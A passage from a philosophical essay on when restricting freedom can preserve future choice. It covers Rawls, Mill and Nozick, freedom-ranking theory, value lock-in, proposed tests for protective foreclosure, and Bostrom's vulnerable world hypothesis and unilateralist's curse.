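Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), sets a stricter standard than Popper for restraining the intolerant. He asks which principles people would agree to in an "original position", where nobody knows their own place in society or their moral and religious convictions. He thinks they would give certain basic liberties priority over economic and social benefits, so that a society may restrict liberty only for the sake of liberty.

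Under the rule, a restriction that falls on everyone must strengthen the whole system of liberty they share. If a restriction leaves some people with less liberty than others, it must be acceptable to those with less.

His argument about an intolerant sect runs like this:

1. People may complain only about violations of principles they accept themselves, so an intolerant sect cannot complain if others refuse to tolerate it.
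2. The sect's inability to complain does not give anyone a right to suppress it, because denying equal liberty without sufficient reason is unjust and others may object to the injustice.
3. People in the original position would keep a right of self-preservation, since justice does not require them to stand by while others destroy the basis of their existence.
4. The tolerant may therefore restrain the sect only when they sincerely and with reason believe that their own security and the institutions of liberty are in danger.

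Rawls expects that a just society will rarely need to restrict an intolerant sect's liberty. People who benefit from a just constitution tend to become loyal to it over time, so a sect that enjoys equal liberty will probably lose its intolerance. This fails if the sect is strong enough to impose its will at once, or grows too fast for loyalty to develop. Rawls says that philosophy alone cannot resolve that case.

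Critics object that a society which waits for a constitutional crisis before acting may find, like the driver 60 metres from the cliff, that it has waited too long. Rawls's standard of evidence makes the problem harder. He would limit freedom of conscience only when the expected harm to public order is reasonably certain or imminent, not when it is merely possible or even probable. If the same standard applied to weapons, nobody could ban a project with a 5 percent chance of ending civilization.

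Rawls's rule that liberty may be limited only for the sake of liberty probably does not apply to weapons. Pomona College's *Rawls on liberty* (2006), a course handout, lists his basic liberties: voting and holding office, speech and assembly, conscience and thought, freedom of the person with the right to hold personal property, and freedom from arbitrary arrest. Building a pathogen that could kill everyone is not among them, so a ban on building one needs a much weaker justification than a ban on preaching. But banning publication of the recipe, searching people's homes for it, and forbidding a majority to elect a permanent ruler would all affect basic liberties.

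Rawls also considers what kind of evidence supports the claim of danger. Thomas Aquinas defended executing heretics because they corrupt the faith, which he held to be the life of the soul. John Locke would not tolerate atheists because he thought nobody could rely on them to honor the bonds of civil society. Rawls rejects both conclusions but considers the arguments fundamentally different, because experience could show Locke's claim about public order to be false, while no evidence available to everyone could settle the article of faith on which Aquinas relied.

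A forecast that engineered pathogens could cause extinction is more like Locke's claim. But people can never test it directly, because nobody would survive to confirm it. They must rely on laboratory results, accidents and smaller outbreaks, which are weaker evidence than the "common experience" Rawls asks for. His standard still excludes a ban based only on one group's vision of the proper future.

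### The man who sells himself into slavery

The people restrained in the arguments of Kant, Popper and Rawls threaten somebody else. Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), considers a man who threatens only his own freedom. Mill generally opposes interfering with choices that affect only the person who makes them. He makes an exception for a contract to become a slave, which he thinks should be void:

1. Others should respect a person's choices about his own life because the choices show what he wants or can at least endure, and because he usually serves his own good best by pursuing it in his own way.
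2. A man who sells himself into slavery gives up all later use of his liberty in a single act.
3. Respecting this choice would therefore defeat the purpose of leaving him free to choose.
4. So the principle of freedom does not require that he be "free not to be free".

The first premise depends on the claim that people know themselves and their needs best. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is part of why Mill thinks they should pursue their own good in their own way. A man who signs the contract at twenty may know what he wants then, but he has no such advantage in judging what he will want at fifty, and the contract stops him from acting on what he learns in between.

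Opponents of paternalism, the practice of restricting people for their own good, reply that the man's life belongs to him. They see freedom as authority over one's own life, including the right to give that authority away. Robert Nozick wrote in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a free system would allow a person to sell himself into slavery. Joel Feinberg, in *Harm to Self* (1986), also treated personal autonomy as a kind of sovereignty. But he allowed that a state might still refuse to enforce slavery contracts, because it can rarely be sure that the consent was voluntary and a mistake would do enormous harm.

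Mill's argument also seems to prove too much. Suicide ends all later use of liberty too, and joining an army or a strict religious order ends much of it. Anyone who accepts the second and third premises has to explain why those choices are different.

Mill's defenders can answer part of this by pointing out that voiding the contract removes only the man's option of making his servitude binding. He can still serve his master for life, but the law will not force him to return if he leaves. A ban on permanent seizures of power could similarly leave a people free to obey one ruler for as long as they like without losing the right to stop. This answer doesn't help with suicide, which cannot be reversed, and there Mill's argument does conflict with the view that people own their lives.

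### Freedom as a goal and freedom as a constraint

These arguments all support limiting freedom for the sake of freedom, which can mean two things. It may mean that society should produce as much freedom as possible, so a small loss is justified if it leads to a larger gain. Or it may mean that each person has a right not to be dominated, in which case stopping a would-be dominator takes away nothing he was entitled to and doesn't need a larger gain to justify it.

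Nozick distinguished between treating rights as a goal and treating them as side constraints. Someone who treats rights as a goal tries to minimise total rights violations, and may violate one person's rights to prevent several worse violations. Nozick called this a "utilitarianism of rights". Side constraints forbid violating rights in pursuit of any goal, even the goal of fewer violations. Nozick defended the second view by arguing that each person has only one life, and that using him to benefit others doesn't make up for his loss.

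Kant's man in the cellar doorway fits the second view. In *Rawls and Liberalism*, Nagel traces this part of the liberal tradition to Locke and Kant's idea that each individual is morally sovereign. Popper could accept either view.

Rawls sometimes treats liberty as a quantity to maximise and sometimes rejects that approach. When he discusses constitutional limits on majority rule, he recommends adjusting them until the danger of losing any more control over rulers just balances the added security for other liberties. But in the opening chapter, *Justice as Fairness*, he denies that a greater good for others can make up for some people's loss of freedom. He also insists that restraining an intolerant sect is not a way of maximising liberty, because the sect's freedom is limited only by principles it would itself accept in the original position.

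The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected in 1973 that we cannot settle most conflicts between liberties by asking which arrangement contains more liberty, because the answer depends on how much each liberty matters. He also attacked Rawls's assumption, quoted in the Pomona College handout, that nobody suffers from having a greater liberty. A liberty that everyone has benefits each person but also exposes him to other people's use of it. Having the option to build a doomsday device may not harm a person, but he may still be killed because others have it too.

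Rawls later revised his principle in *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, a 1981 lecture at the University of Michigan. He replaced the "most extensive total system" of liberties with a fully adequate scheme that is the same for everyone. This revision moves him away from the first reading.

The two readings disagree about whether it is acceptable to close a harmless person's option to protect many others. Suppose forty families have the right to fish in a bay. Slavers land there in similar boats and carry off ten people a year. If the authorities closed the bay to all boats, patrols could easily spot the slavers and stop them.

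On the first reading, the authorities should close the bay if ten people's freedom from slavery outweighs forty families' fishing, which it surely does. On the second, the authorities may use force against the slavers, but the families are not hindering anyone's freedom. Taking away their fishing rights treats them as a means of protecting other people.

Nozick did allow a community to prohibit some risky activities, even though most people who engage in them would never hurt anyone, if it compensates the people the prohibition disadvantages. His example was forbidding an epileptic to drive. The patrols cannot tell fishermen from slavers at a distance, so a similar argument might justify closing the bay and paying the families. It would not justify closing the bay without compensation just because doing so increased total freedom.

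Preventing domination is another reason to restrict people who have done no harm. In *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, Schmidt and Barrett (2023) describe the republican theory of freedom, on which one person dominates another by having uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if that power is never used. A well-meaning group with a doomsday weapon has such power over everybody, even if it firmly intends never to use the weapon, whereas the fishermen have it over no one. A republican can therefore object to the weapon without calling the group wicked or predicting an attack, which fills the gap Kant left between wishing and acting.

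However, republican theory does not automatically favour the second reading. Schmidt and Barrett observe that recent liberal and republican theorists often treat freedom as a good that comes in degrees and that society should promote. Such a republican might close the bay without compensation if doing so reduced domination overall. A republican can reject this trade-off only by holding that each person's claim against domination limits what others may do, even to reduce domination elsewhere.

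The readings differ less when the danger is very large. Schmidt and Barrett cite Nozick for the view that preventing "catastrophic moral horrors" might override freedom and property rights, though Nozick left this question open and hoped largely to avoid it. Anyone who accepts the exception can justify closing the bay without compensation to save eight billion people, but not to save eleven. Whether the exception applies is much less clear when closing the bay would only lower the chance of a catastrophe from one in a million to one in two million.

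### When the subject is humanity over centuries

Later generations cannot consent to a ban that people impose today. Schmidt and Barrett suggest that its defenders might appeal to hypothetical consent, meaning what later people would agree to if someone could ask them. Their answer is fairly easy to guess for a ban on a doomsday device, since people need to be alive to carry out almost any plan. It is harder to guess for a ban that also delays medicines.

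Rawls discusses the related problem of how to decide for people who cannot decide for themselves. Suppose someone forces a religious believer to undergo a psychological treatment that converts him to another faith, which he then sincerely accepts. Rawls warns that the believer's later approval does not justify the treatment. Likewise, a generation that forbids something and raises its children to agree cannot treat their agreement as proof that the ban was right.

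Mill's argument against slavery contracts is in one respect stronger when applied to permanent dictatorship. Anti-paternalists defend a man's right to sell himself because he is choosing his own future, but a generation that gives a ruler permanent power also gives away the freedom of people who had no part in the decision. Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued in *The Social Contract* (1762) that even if a man could give himself away, he could not give away his children. Rawls imagined city-states that had always killed their prisoners of war and then agreed by treaty to enslave them instead. He thought this might be an improvement, but only if the slavery was not hereditary. So a person can accept Nozick's view of slavery contracts and still reject a permanent dictatorship that everyone alive has voted for.

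But permanently closing an option to protect future choice also binds people who had no part in the decision. According to Schmidt and Barrett, some republicans hold that each generation dominates later ones, because it has uncontrolled power to influence their lives and they can do nothing to it in return. The political theorist Ludvig Beckman replies that present governments cannot rule future people, who can repeal or change any law they inherit.

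Beckman's reply works for an ordinary ban, but not for an extinct species, a ruler whom nobody can remove, or an option closed permanently. If the republicans are right, living people hold this power whether or not they ban anything, and they can limit it by giving up the ability to build a doomsday device.

The long timescale creates a problem for anyone who treats freedom as a quantity to maximise. Schmidt and Barrett report an estimate by MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves that about 100 trillion people may live in the future if humanity stays on Earth. By that estimate, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a trillion would preserve the lives and freedom of 100 people on average. If every person's freedom counts equally, maximising freedom could justify imprisoning 99 harmless people for life to achieve an undetectable reduction. Few people would accept this, which gives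 them a reason to treat freedom as at least partly a constraint.

A theory on which people should minimise violations of freedom does even worse. Extinction would reduce future violations to zero, so the doomsday device would count as a success under this theory. Schmidt and Barrett raise this difficulty for a duty to prevent injustice. To avoid it, a theory that treats freedom as a goal must be based on the value of people actually having choices, which makes it a loss if no one exists to have them.

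Treating freedom as a constraint has a different weakness. A constraint protects people who have claims, and it is hard to see how people who never exist could have any. Schmidt and Barrett ask who has been treated unjustly if no future people come into existence. On this view, the main victims of a doomsday device are the people it kills. Their claims are more than enough to justify stopping it, but those claims would be just as strong if humanity had only a century left. A permanent tyranny is different because its later subjects do exist, and each has a complaint against it.

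Scale also affects how long people can safely wait. If a tolerant society restrains a sect too late, it may suffer years of oppression and then recover, and neighbouring countries may stay free throughout. That possibility helps justify Popper's patience and Rawls's demand for strong evidence. A civilization-ending weapon would allow no recovery anywhere, which is a good reason to act on a lower probability of harm than Rawls requires for restricting conscience. That reason is much weaker if the ban is also irrevocable, because people could not later correct a mistaken ban.

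## Tests for telling protection from lock-in

A state religion that nobody may ever leave and a ban on doomsday weapons both permanently remove options. People who oppose the religion and support the ban need a way to tell the two apart. Comparing the futures that remain open with and without each measure will not work, because that comparison can never favour the ban.

Let F be the set of complete futures that people can still bring about from today, and F′ the set that remains under a ban. By definition, the ban removes at least one future. It adds none, because people can already reach every future in F′ by imposing the ban. So F contains everything in F′ and more. The economists Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, start from the axiom that adding options never reduces freedom, and they expect any sensible ranking to satisfy it. If one set ranks above another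 only when it contains everything in the other and more, F′ therefore always ranks below F.

Waiting to see what happens does not help. Suppose the society with three recoverable futures and one ruinous one leaves ruin available and falls into it. Ruin is then its only future, while a society that banned ruin still has the other three. Neither set of futures contains the other, so inclusion does not rank even the ruined society below the protected one.

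Comparing people one at a time has the same problem. Basteck and Lojkine (2025), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, study procedures in which nobody gains by lying about what they want. They define a person's menu as the outcomes she could get by changing her request while everyone else's stays the same. If any outcome could be her favourite, one procedure serves her at least as well as another in every case only if her menu under the first always includes everything on her menu under the second. Anyone who loses an item from her menu is therefore worse off under some preferences she might have had. Basteck and Lojkine note in a footnote that a dictatorship maximises freedom by this standard, because no alternative gives more freedom to everybody, including the dictator.

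### Counting and weighting futures

When neither set contains the other, one can still count. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that three plausible axioms leave no other method:

1. All situations with only one option offer the same freedom.
2. Two options offer more freedom than one of them alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets does not change which of them offers more freedom.

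Pattanaik and Xu themselves call the resulting principle "naive". Under it, a ban ranks below no ban on the day it takes effect, because it removes at least one option. The first axiom also implies that a world whose only future is extinction offers as much freedom as one whose only future is flourishing.

Someone could reply that extinction deserves no weight. Puppe and Xu make this precise using essential options, which are options whose removal reduces freedom. On one interpretation, an option is essential if a reasonable person might rank it first. To compare two sets of options, Puppe and Xu pool them, find the essential options in the pool, and count how many each set contains.

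Suppose no reasonable person would rank ruin first among the four futures. Then only the other three are essential, and F and F′ both contain all three, so they score the same. The weighting removes the ban's disadvantage, but any advantage has to come from what is likely to happen later if ruin stays available.

Even the tie depends on who counts as reasonable. A person who sincerely believes that humanity should end would rank extinction first, and including her preference makes ruin essential again. Puppe and Xu's rule can also be circular, ranking one set above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first. They conclude that a good ranking needs more information than their rule uses.

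One could tell protection from lock-in by judging which futures are good, but people who want to keep the future open usually doubt that anyone can do this reliably. The alternative is to compare how options affect later choices, whatever one thinks of the outcome.

### Five structural tests

Existing arguments contain most of what such a line would need, though none of the writers discussed here draws it in full. Five tests can be reconstructed from them:

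1. *Target*: the option to be closed is itself choice-ending, so that taking it would leave later people with almost no futures to choose between.
2. *Necessity*: no less restrictive measure would deal with the danger.
3. *Narrowness*: the foreclosure closes as little as possible besides its target.
4. *Neutrality*: people with rival views of the good can still pursue the futures they want.
5. *Self-application*: the foreclosure, together with whatever enforces it, passes the test it imposes on others, so it is not choice-ending itself.

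The target test is implicit in MacAskill's lock-in paradox, in which small lock-ins are justified only as a defence against a thorough one. The necessity and narrowness tests come from law, where courts ask similar questions about limits on rights. Applying them to humanity's future is a reconstruction. The neutrality test adapts an idea from Rawls that MacAskill has extended to whole societies. The self-application test is the oldest of the five, since Kant required coercion to fit a law that also binds the person who uses it.

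A measure that fails the target test is not a protective foreclosure, though it may be right for another reason. A measure that passes the target test but fails another may still protect later choice, while sacrificing too much or serving the interests of whoever imposed it.

#### Target

Preserving future choice can justify closing an option only if that option threatens future choice. A ban on abolishing elections passes this test, but a ban on a party with a ruinous economic policy fails it, because voters can vote the party out after four years and adopt a different policy.

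The target test works badly when choice disappears slowly. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, describes how shallow entrenchment can turn into deep entrenchment. A group might at first only make sure it stays in power, then later start fixing particular laws or values, without anyone having planned this. He thinks the point of no return could come well before anyone has the means to hold power indefinitely. Each step on its own leaves plenty of choice, so a ban on any single step fails the test, just as nobody could label the robot's opening move unsafe without knowing what followed.

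A looser test that covered anything making a choice-ending outcome more likely would include these steps, but it would also include much of ordinary politics. A popular leader's second term, for example, makes dictatorship slightly more likely than the first did.

#### Necessity

A harsher measure closes off futures unnecessarily if a milder one would work equally well. MacAskill suggests rules to stop any country from growing too populous, comparing them to antitrust law, which stops one company from dominating a market. But American antitrust law targets unfair ways of gaining or keeping a monopoly, and doesn't punish a company merely for growing large by winning customers. Similarly, if the fear is that a populous country will conquer its neighbours, limits on its armed forces or a defensive alliance address that threat directly and leave people free to move to the countries they prefer.

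The strong world government in *Beyond Existential Risk* shows how the test can go wrong, since its expected value is 0.95V, against 0.99V for doing nothing. Suppose, using invented figures, that a treaty on laboratory inspections would cut the risk of extinction from 1 percent to 0.1 percent and lower the future's value by only 0.5 percent. The treaty's expected value would be 0.999 × 0.995V, or about 0.994V, the highest of the three.

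Yet if a milder measure counts only when it is exactly as effective, the treaty doesn't count, because it leaves a risk of 0.1 percent. The world government then passes the necessity test even though it is worse than doing nothing. Avoiding this result requires judging whether the extra safety is worth the extra restriction, which no purely structural test can do. It is also hard to get evidence about whether a milder measure would work. With most dangers, a government can try the mild measure first and tighten it if it fails, but here a failure could leave nobody to tighten it.

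#### Narrowness

Bans tend to rule out more than their target, and the excess counts against them. Nozick's rule that no community may impose its vision on the rest is meant to prevent permanent domination. A rule that no community may teach that conquest is right has the same aim, but it would also rule out several religions and a good deal of political philosophy. Nozick's rule is better because it is narrower, and most liberals would agree.

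It is hard to measure how much choice a ban removes. *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value* (Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs, 2025) compares ten ways of walking to work with a set that contains one way of walking and one of cycling. The smaller set arguably offers more freedom, because its options differ more. So a ban that removes nine similar footpaths may reduce freedom less than a ban that removes the only bicycle.

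Basteck and Lojkine deal with part of this problem by merging outcomes if a person would be indifferent between them whatever her preferences. Their method doesn't merge a red car and a blue one, the standard example of a trivial choice, because some people care about the colour. Narrow bans are also easier to evade. If a law bans only one dangerous design, people can build a slightly different one, so the narrowest rule may be too narrow to work.

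#### Neutrality

Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. In his essay on viatopia for Forethought, MacAskill extends this idea to "societal primary goods", which benefit a society whichever future its people are aiming for. His tentative list includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, gains from trade and very low levels of catastrophic risk.

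A ban on doomsday weapons passes the neutrality test almost perfectly, because people with values as different as those of monks and hedonists all need a world to live in. A permanent state religion fails because it closes off every future except the one its believers want.

The neutrality test is hard to apply to people whose idea of a good future dictates how everyone else lives. If a movement wants all of humanity to live permanently under one revealed law, a ban on permanent domination rules out the future it wants. If neutrality means that every view must keep all of its future, no ban on permanent power can pass. The test is usable only in a weaker form, in which each view keeps its future except for the part that denies other people theirs. That exception is a liberal one, which the movement has no reason of its own to accept.

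The weaker form still excludes some proposals by advocates of openness. For example, institutions built to promote moral exploration would disadvantage a believer whose conscience tells her to stop exploring, even if she doesn't want to convert anyone. Schliesser complains that MacAskill pays little attention to conscience.

#### Self-application

A rule against permanent power creates such power if it exempts the body that enforces it. Hanson makes this objection to the long reflection in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. Central powers strong enough to protect the reflection, or to limit competition between nations, might themselves lock in the world's values, and he thinks MacAskill never considers this risk. Hanson grants that competition may also make values converge in the long run, but he guesses that they would converge much faster if people gave central organisations the power to regulate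 competition.

The test gives bad results when people apply it to one ban at a time. An irrevocable ban on a single weapon leaves nearly every future open, so it passes. A thousand such bans might each pass for the same reason, yet together settle most of what later generations would want to decide. The test therefore has to cover all the bans together, which makes the result for a new ban depend on how many are already in place. Two bans of identical design could get different results if one is proposed later than the other.

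### The permanent abolition of slavery

Permanently abolishing slavery fails the target test, even though hardly anyone today thinks later generations should keep the option of bringing it back. It fails because slaveholding societies still had many futures open to them, and most eventually chose abolition. Permanent abolition also fails the strict form of neutrality, since slaveholders lose the society they wanted.

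This shows that keeping the future open is only one of several reasons to close an option permanently, which does not refute the tests. Slavery wrongs the person enslaved, and that would be enough to forbid it even if it had no effect on humanity's range of futures.

Basteck and Lojkine's work suggests a structural description of the wrong. They separate a person's freedom, meaning her influence over her own outcomes, from her power over the outcomes of others. Economists call a person "bossy" if she can change what somebody else gets without changing what she gets, and Basteck and Lojkine interpret this as having more power over others than freedom. A slaveholder who can send a man to another plantation without affecting his own life is bossy in this sense. Abolition takes away his excess power and gives the people he held more options.

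A rule against all power over others would go much too far, because freedom often involves such power. When there are as many objects as people and each person gets one, nobody can change which object she gets without changing what someone else gets. If two families want the same house, one family's freedom to take it is also power over where the other lives.

The magazine Prospect cites the slave trade as a warning against locking in today's principles. Applied consistently, the warning also applies to locking in abolition. But if abolition were somehow a mistake, people could discover that more easily than they could discover that slavery is one, because everyone affected by abolition would be free to argue against it. Under slavery, nobody has to listen to the people who know most about what is wrong with it.

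### A unanimous decision to die out

Suppose everyone alive freely agrees to have no more children. The agreement would eventually end all human choice, so a ban on it passes the target test as easily as a ban on a doomsday device. But enforcing the ban would mean forcing people to have children against everyone's wishes. Since nobody alive would want to enforce it, the only possible enforcer is an institution, or perhaps a machine, that an earlier generation built and put beyond its descendants' control. A ban that depends on such an enforcer badly fails self-application.

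The target test treats the agreement and the doomsday device alike because its result doesn't depend on whose choice ends or whether they agreed. The device takes choice away from billions of people who want to keep it, while the agreement takes it only from people who consent and from people who will never exist, whose claim to it is doubtful. Someone could still object to dying out because the loss of humanity's future would be immense, but that objection rests on the value of the future and has little to do with defending choice.

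An agreement to stop having children can be reversed for decades, until the youngest people are too old to have them, and a small community that changed its mind could keep humanity going. A milder measure, a law protecting such a community from pressure, does much better on the tests because it closes only the option of forcing the community to comply.

### Settling other star systems

Space settlement might permanently decide who controls each star system, even though it seems to open futures by letting people try many ways of living on many worlds. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that a settled system may be very easy to defend, even against a much richer attacker, because the distances are enormous, targets are hard to hit across light years, and defenders could surround themselves with protective dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker came for. If so, the first groups to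 arrive could keep their systems and their values for as long as civilization lasts.

Settlement is a mixed case under the target test, because settlers can go on choosing how to live but nobody can later change who owns the stars. A permanent ban on settlement would fail the neutrality test, because it would close every future that extends beyond the solar system, and *Beyond Existential Risk* puts the number of accessible star systems at roughly 10²². It would probably fail the necessity test too, because the paper suggests a temporary ban on settling or claiming extraterrestrial resources, along with treaties that lapse unless governments reauthorise them.

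Any restriction on settlement has to come before the first departures, so the usual advice to wait for signs of harm doesn't apply. Once settlers hold a defensible system, correcting the allocation would mean fighting a war that the defenders are likely to win. A permanent ban wouldn't keep the stars unclaimed forever, either. Hanson expects any power from Earth to have to compete with expanding alien civilizations in roughly a billion years.

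### Ordinary irreversible change

Every act permanently closes some futures, and so does doing nothing. If a village fells an old oak, it cannot get the tree back, but leaving it standing means going without its timber this winter. Closing off a future is therefore not enough to make a choice a lock-in, because every choice would then qualify.

To separate ordinary change from lock-in, one needs a baseline, a description of how things would otherwise go. *Beyond Existential Risk* defines its baseline as an action in which one simply wastes the time or money under one's control. It then splits the effect of any other action into two parts:

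ΔEV = (Pₓ − P_b)·K_b + Pₓ·(Kₓ − K_b).

Here P is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if people avoid it. The subscript x stands for the action and b for the baseline. The first part is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the change in how good the future is if people avoid catastrophe. For the strong world government, the parts are 0.01V and −0.05V. A foreclosure can therefore protect against catastrophe and still do the damage of a lock-in by making the future that follows worse.

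This baseline suits a single donor, because one person's wasted year has little effect on the world, but it suits humanity less well. Consider a language with 200 speakers, the youngest of them aged sixty. If the baseline is the world as it is today, a government that does nothing allows an irreversible loss. If the baseline is what will happen anyway, doing nothing loses nothing, and language schools would add a possible future in which the language survives. People who disagree about whether inaction forecloses anything are often using different baselines without noticing.

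Even with an agreed baseline, the test needs a threshold, or felling any oak would require a hearing. *Beyond Existential Risk* reserves the term "grand challenges" for events where the surrounding decisions change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least one part in a thousand. A similar threshold would exempt felling oaks and building most roads. But that threshold is defined in terms of value, so anyone who uses it to judge losses of choice has to say how much a lost range of choices is worth.

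### Locking in only what reduces lock-in

A single rule might replace all five tests. It allows people to lock something in only if doing so reduces the risk of harmful lock-in, which is called positive lock-in. The usual examples are the survival of humanity, a rule that nobody may ever ban criticism, and lasting competition that prevents anyone from monopolising a market or a culture.

The proposal works best for the rule about criticism, which imposes little burden, favours no doctrine and leaves every permanent arrangement, including itself, open to challenge. The proposal also handles slow entrenchment better than the target test does, because it is based on how a measure affects the risk and does not require any single act to end choice.

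Its weakness is that people have to know what causes lock-in to apply it, and they disagree about the causes. MacAskill expects unregulated competition between cultures to end in lock-in, so he favours limiting it. Someone who shares Hanson's view would protect competition from regulators, whom they see as the likelier source of fixed values. Both could defend their policy as positive lock-in, but at least one of the policies would make lock-in more likely, and it would be designed to be hard to repeal.

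In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill also worries that committing to only a minimal set of norms might lead inexorably to a more thorough lock-in. He would rather start with short commitments that people can renew. For example, the country leading in AI might pause development of the most advanced systems for one month and then decide whether to pause for another. Or a global convention might spend a month writing a constitution that lasts one year, after which everyone negotiates again.

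Jacob Watts replied to MacAskill's post that a series of ever longer-lasting constitutions, first for a month and then for a year, is also what a slide into lock-in would look like. Another commenter expected opponents of a pause to see a one-month pause as the start of an indefinite one. Short commitments are safer only if people can really decline to renew them, and the record of temporary emergency powers gives some reason to doubt that they can.

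### Futures of vast suffering

A free and democratic society could create billions of beings that live in agony and still pass all five tests. Suppose it votes on the matter every ten years, allows complete freedom of speech and could stop at any time, but never does. Nobody has locked anything in, and the society has as much choice as ever.

People who give priority to preventing suffering would also close this future. They can point out that the beings who suffer are not the ones who choose, so the citizens' range of options does not compensate those beings. The society may correct its mistake after a century, but the correction will not undo the agony of that century.

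*Beyond Existential Risk* concludes that there is no limit to how bad a future can be. It imagines one, Common-sense Infernotopia, in which all the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings through very long lives of excruciating suffering. A decision-maker can accept this future or release a technology that will either make it ten times larger or bring civilization to a painless end before the suffering begins. If a hell ten times larger is ten times as bad, releasing the technology is right only when the chance of the larger hell is below 10 percent. (The paper prints this condition the wrong way round.)

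If there is a limit to how good a future can be, even a chance of about one in 10²² of the worst possible future would make humanity's survival bad on average. This is because, with some 10²² star systems available, the worst future would be far worse than the best one is good. *Beyond Existential Risk* treats this implication as a problem for theories that cap the good. Someone who accepted it would want to foreclose the human future altogether, which is the opposite of what protective foreclosure is for.

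The more moderate form of the suffering-focused view adds one item to the list of things to close, the deliberate creation of suffering on a vast scale. Almost every moral tradition could accept such a ban, so it does well on neutrality, at least until people have to decide whether insects or digital minds can suffer. The reason for the ban, as for the abolition of slavery, is what happens to the victims. It is hard to see on what principle someone who supports permanent abolition could reject it.

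### If somebody knows which future is best

Advocates of openness usually defend it as a means of finding a good future. A critic can accept this and conclude that anyone who already knows what is good should close every other option. Fayard and colleagues describe the corresponding way of valuing options as the "instrumental extreme", where a set is worth exactly as much as its best member, so removing the inferior members does not lower its value.

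Closing options may even bring a gain, because people sometimes choose badly. Suppose three futures are worth 100, 60 and 10, and a free society would reach them with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent. Leaving the choice open is worth 70 on average. A person who knows which future is best and can close the other two can raise that to 100. If openness matters only as a means to good outcomes, she has no reason to keep the other two open.

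MacAskill replies that earlier generations felt equally sure and were wrong. If the rule is to close the other options once you know what is good, then in practice everyone who thinks they know will follow it. Ten movements might have incompatible plans, with only one leading to the best future, worth 100, and each of the others equally likely to lead to a future worth 60 or 10. If chance decides which movement wins, the average value is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 35, or 41.5, well below the 70 from keeping options open.

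In this example, though, closing options is better if the winning movement has more than about a 54 percent chance of being right. People's moral knowledge might one day meet that standard. MacAskill allows for this, since his definition of viatopia includes a society that has irreversibly settled on an excellent course. He and the critic disagree mainly about how anyone could tell that the standard had been met.

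Another reply is that choice is worth something in itself. Fayard and colleagues use a function φ to set how much each option contributes, given its value v. A convex φ exaggerates the best options and comes close to the instrumental extreme, while a concave φ gives inferior options relatively more weight. Suppose two futures are worth 100 and 60, and their contributions add up. If φ squares each value, closing the inferior future removes about 26 percent of the total. If φ takes the square root, closing it removes about 44 percent. In either case, someone who knows for certain which future is best must still show that people would otherwise choose badly often enough to outweigh that loss.

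## Foreclosing doomsday technologies

A ban on doomsday weapons does well on the tests for a protective foreclosure if people know which inventions are doomsday weapons. Inventors often learn what a technology can do only by developing it, and by then others may be able to develop it too. The case for closing off dangerous technologies therefore depends on how likely people are to discover one and what they could do about it afterwards.

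### Inventions that nobody can take back

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom thinks this is mostly luck. People can't put a ball back in the urn, because they can't un-invent a technology.

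Bostrom's main illustration is the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of a nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb later turned out to require plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so difficult to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom imagines a world in which a bomb needed only glass, metal and a battery. Szilard could not have kept that secret for long, because he would have had to tell his colleagues why they should stop publishing. A government ban on physics would have made every expelled student wonder about the reason for it.

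Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

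In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. He finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, which would be over 8,000 people today. Almost none of them can do much damage now, but a single invention could give all of them the means at once. Without much stronger policing and global governance, nobody could reliably stop every one of them, so civilization would be devastated by default.

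Bostrom estimates that persuading half of the would-be attackers to change their minds would cut this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows whether the next dangerous invention would let one person kill a million people, ten million or everyone, and he treats each power of ten as about equally likely. Halving the number of attackers offsets a doubling of destructive power, which is only 0.3 of a power of ten. If the uncertainty covers three to six powers of ten, that is 5 to 10 percent of the range.

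Technology could also devastate civilization even if the residual did nothing. A new weapon might give an advantage to whichever state struck first. Billions of people might each gain from doing something slightly harmful, as in a much worse version of global warming. Or an experiment might have a catastrophic effect that nobody foresaw.

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. That would be horrifying, but the survivors would still have most of their possible futures open to them. Some of the technologies he calls black balls would therefore not end future choice, and the argument for preserving that choice supports permanently foreclosing only the worst of them.

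Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He formulates it without a deadline, with the dangerous capabilities arriving "at some point", so no number of harmless inventions could refute it. The hypothesis is therefore a reason to watch for such capabilities, but a poor reason to ban any particular technology.

### One optimist is enough

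A dangerous project can go ahead even if everyone involved means well. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider several actors who each want what is best for everybody and can each take a certain step alone. If they all follow their own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is best.

Suppose five laboratories are each deciding whether to publish a dangerous result. The true value of publishing is −3, where negative values mean harm, and the laboratories estimate it at −7, −5, −3, −1 and +1. Their average estimate is correct, but the fifth laboratory publishes because its own estimate is positive, and the other four cannot take the result back.

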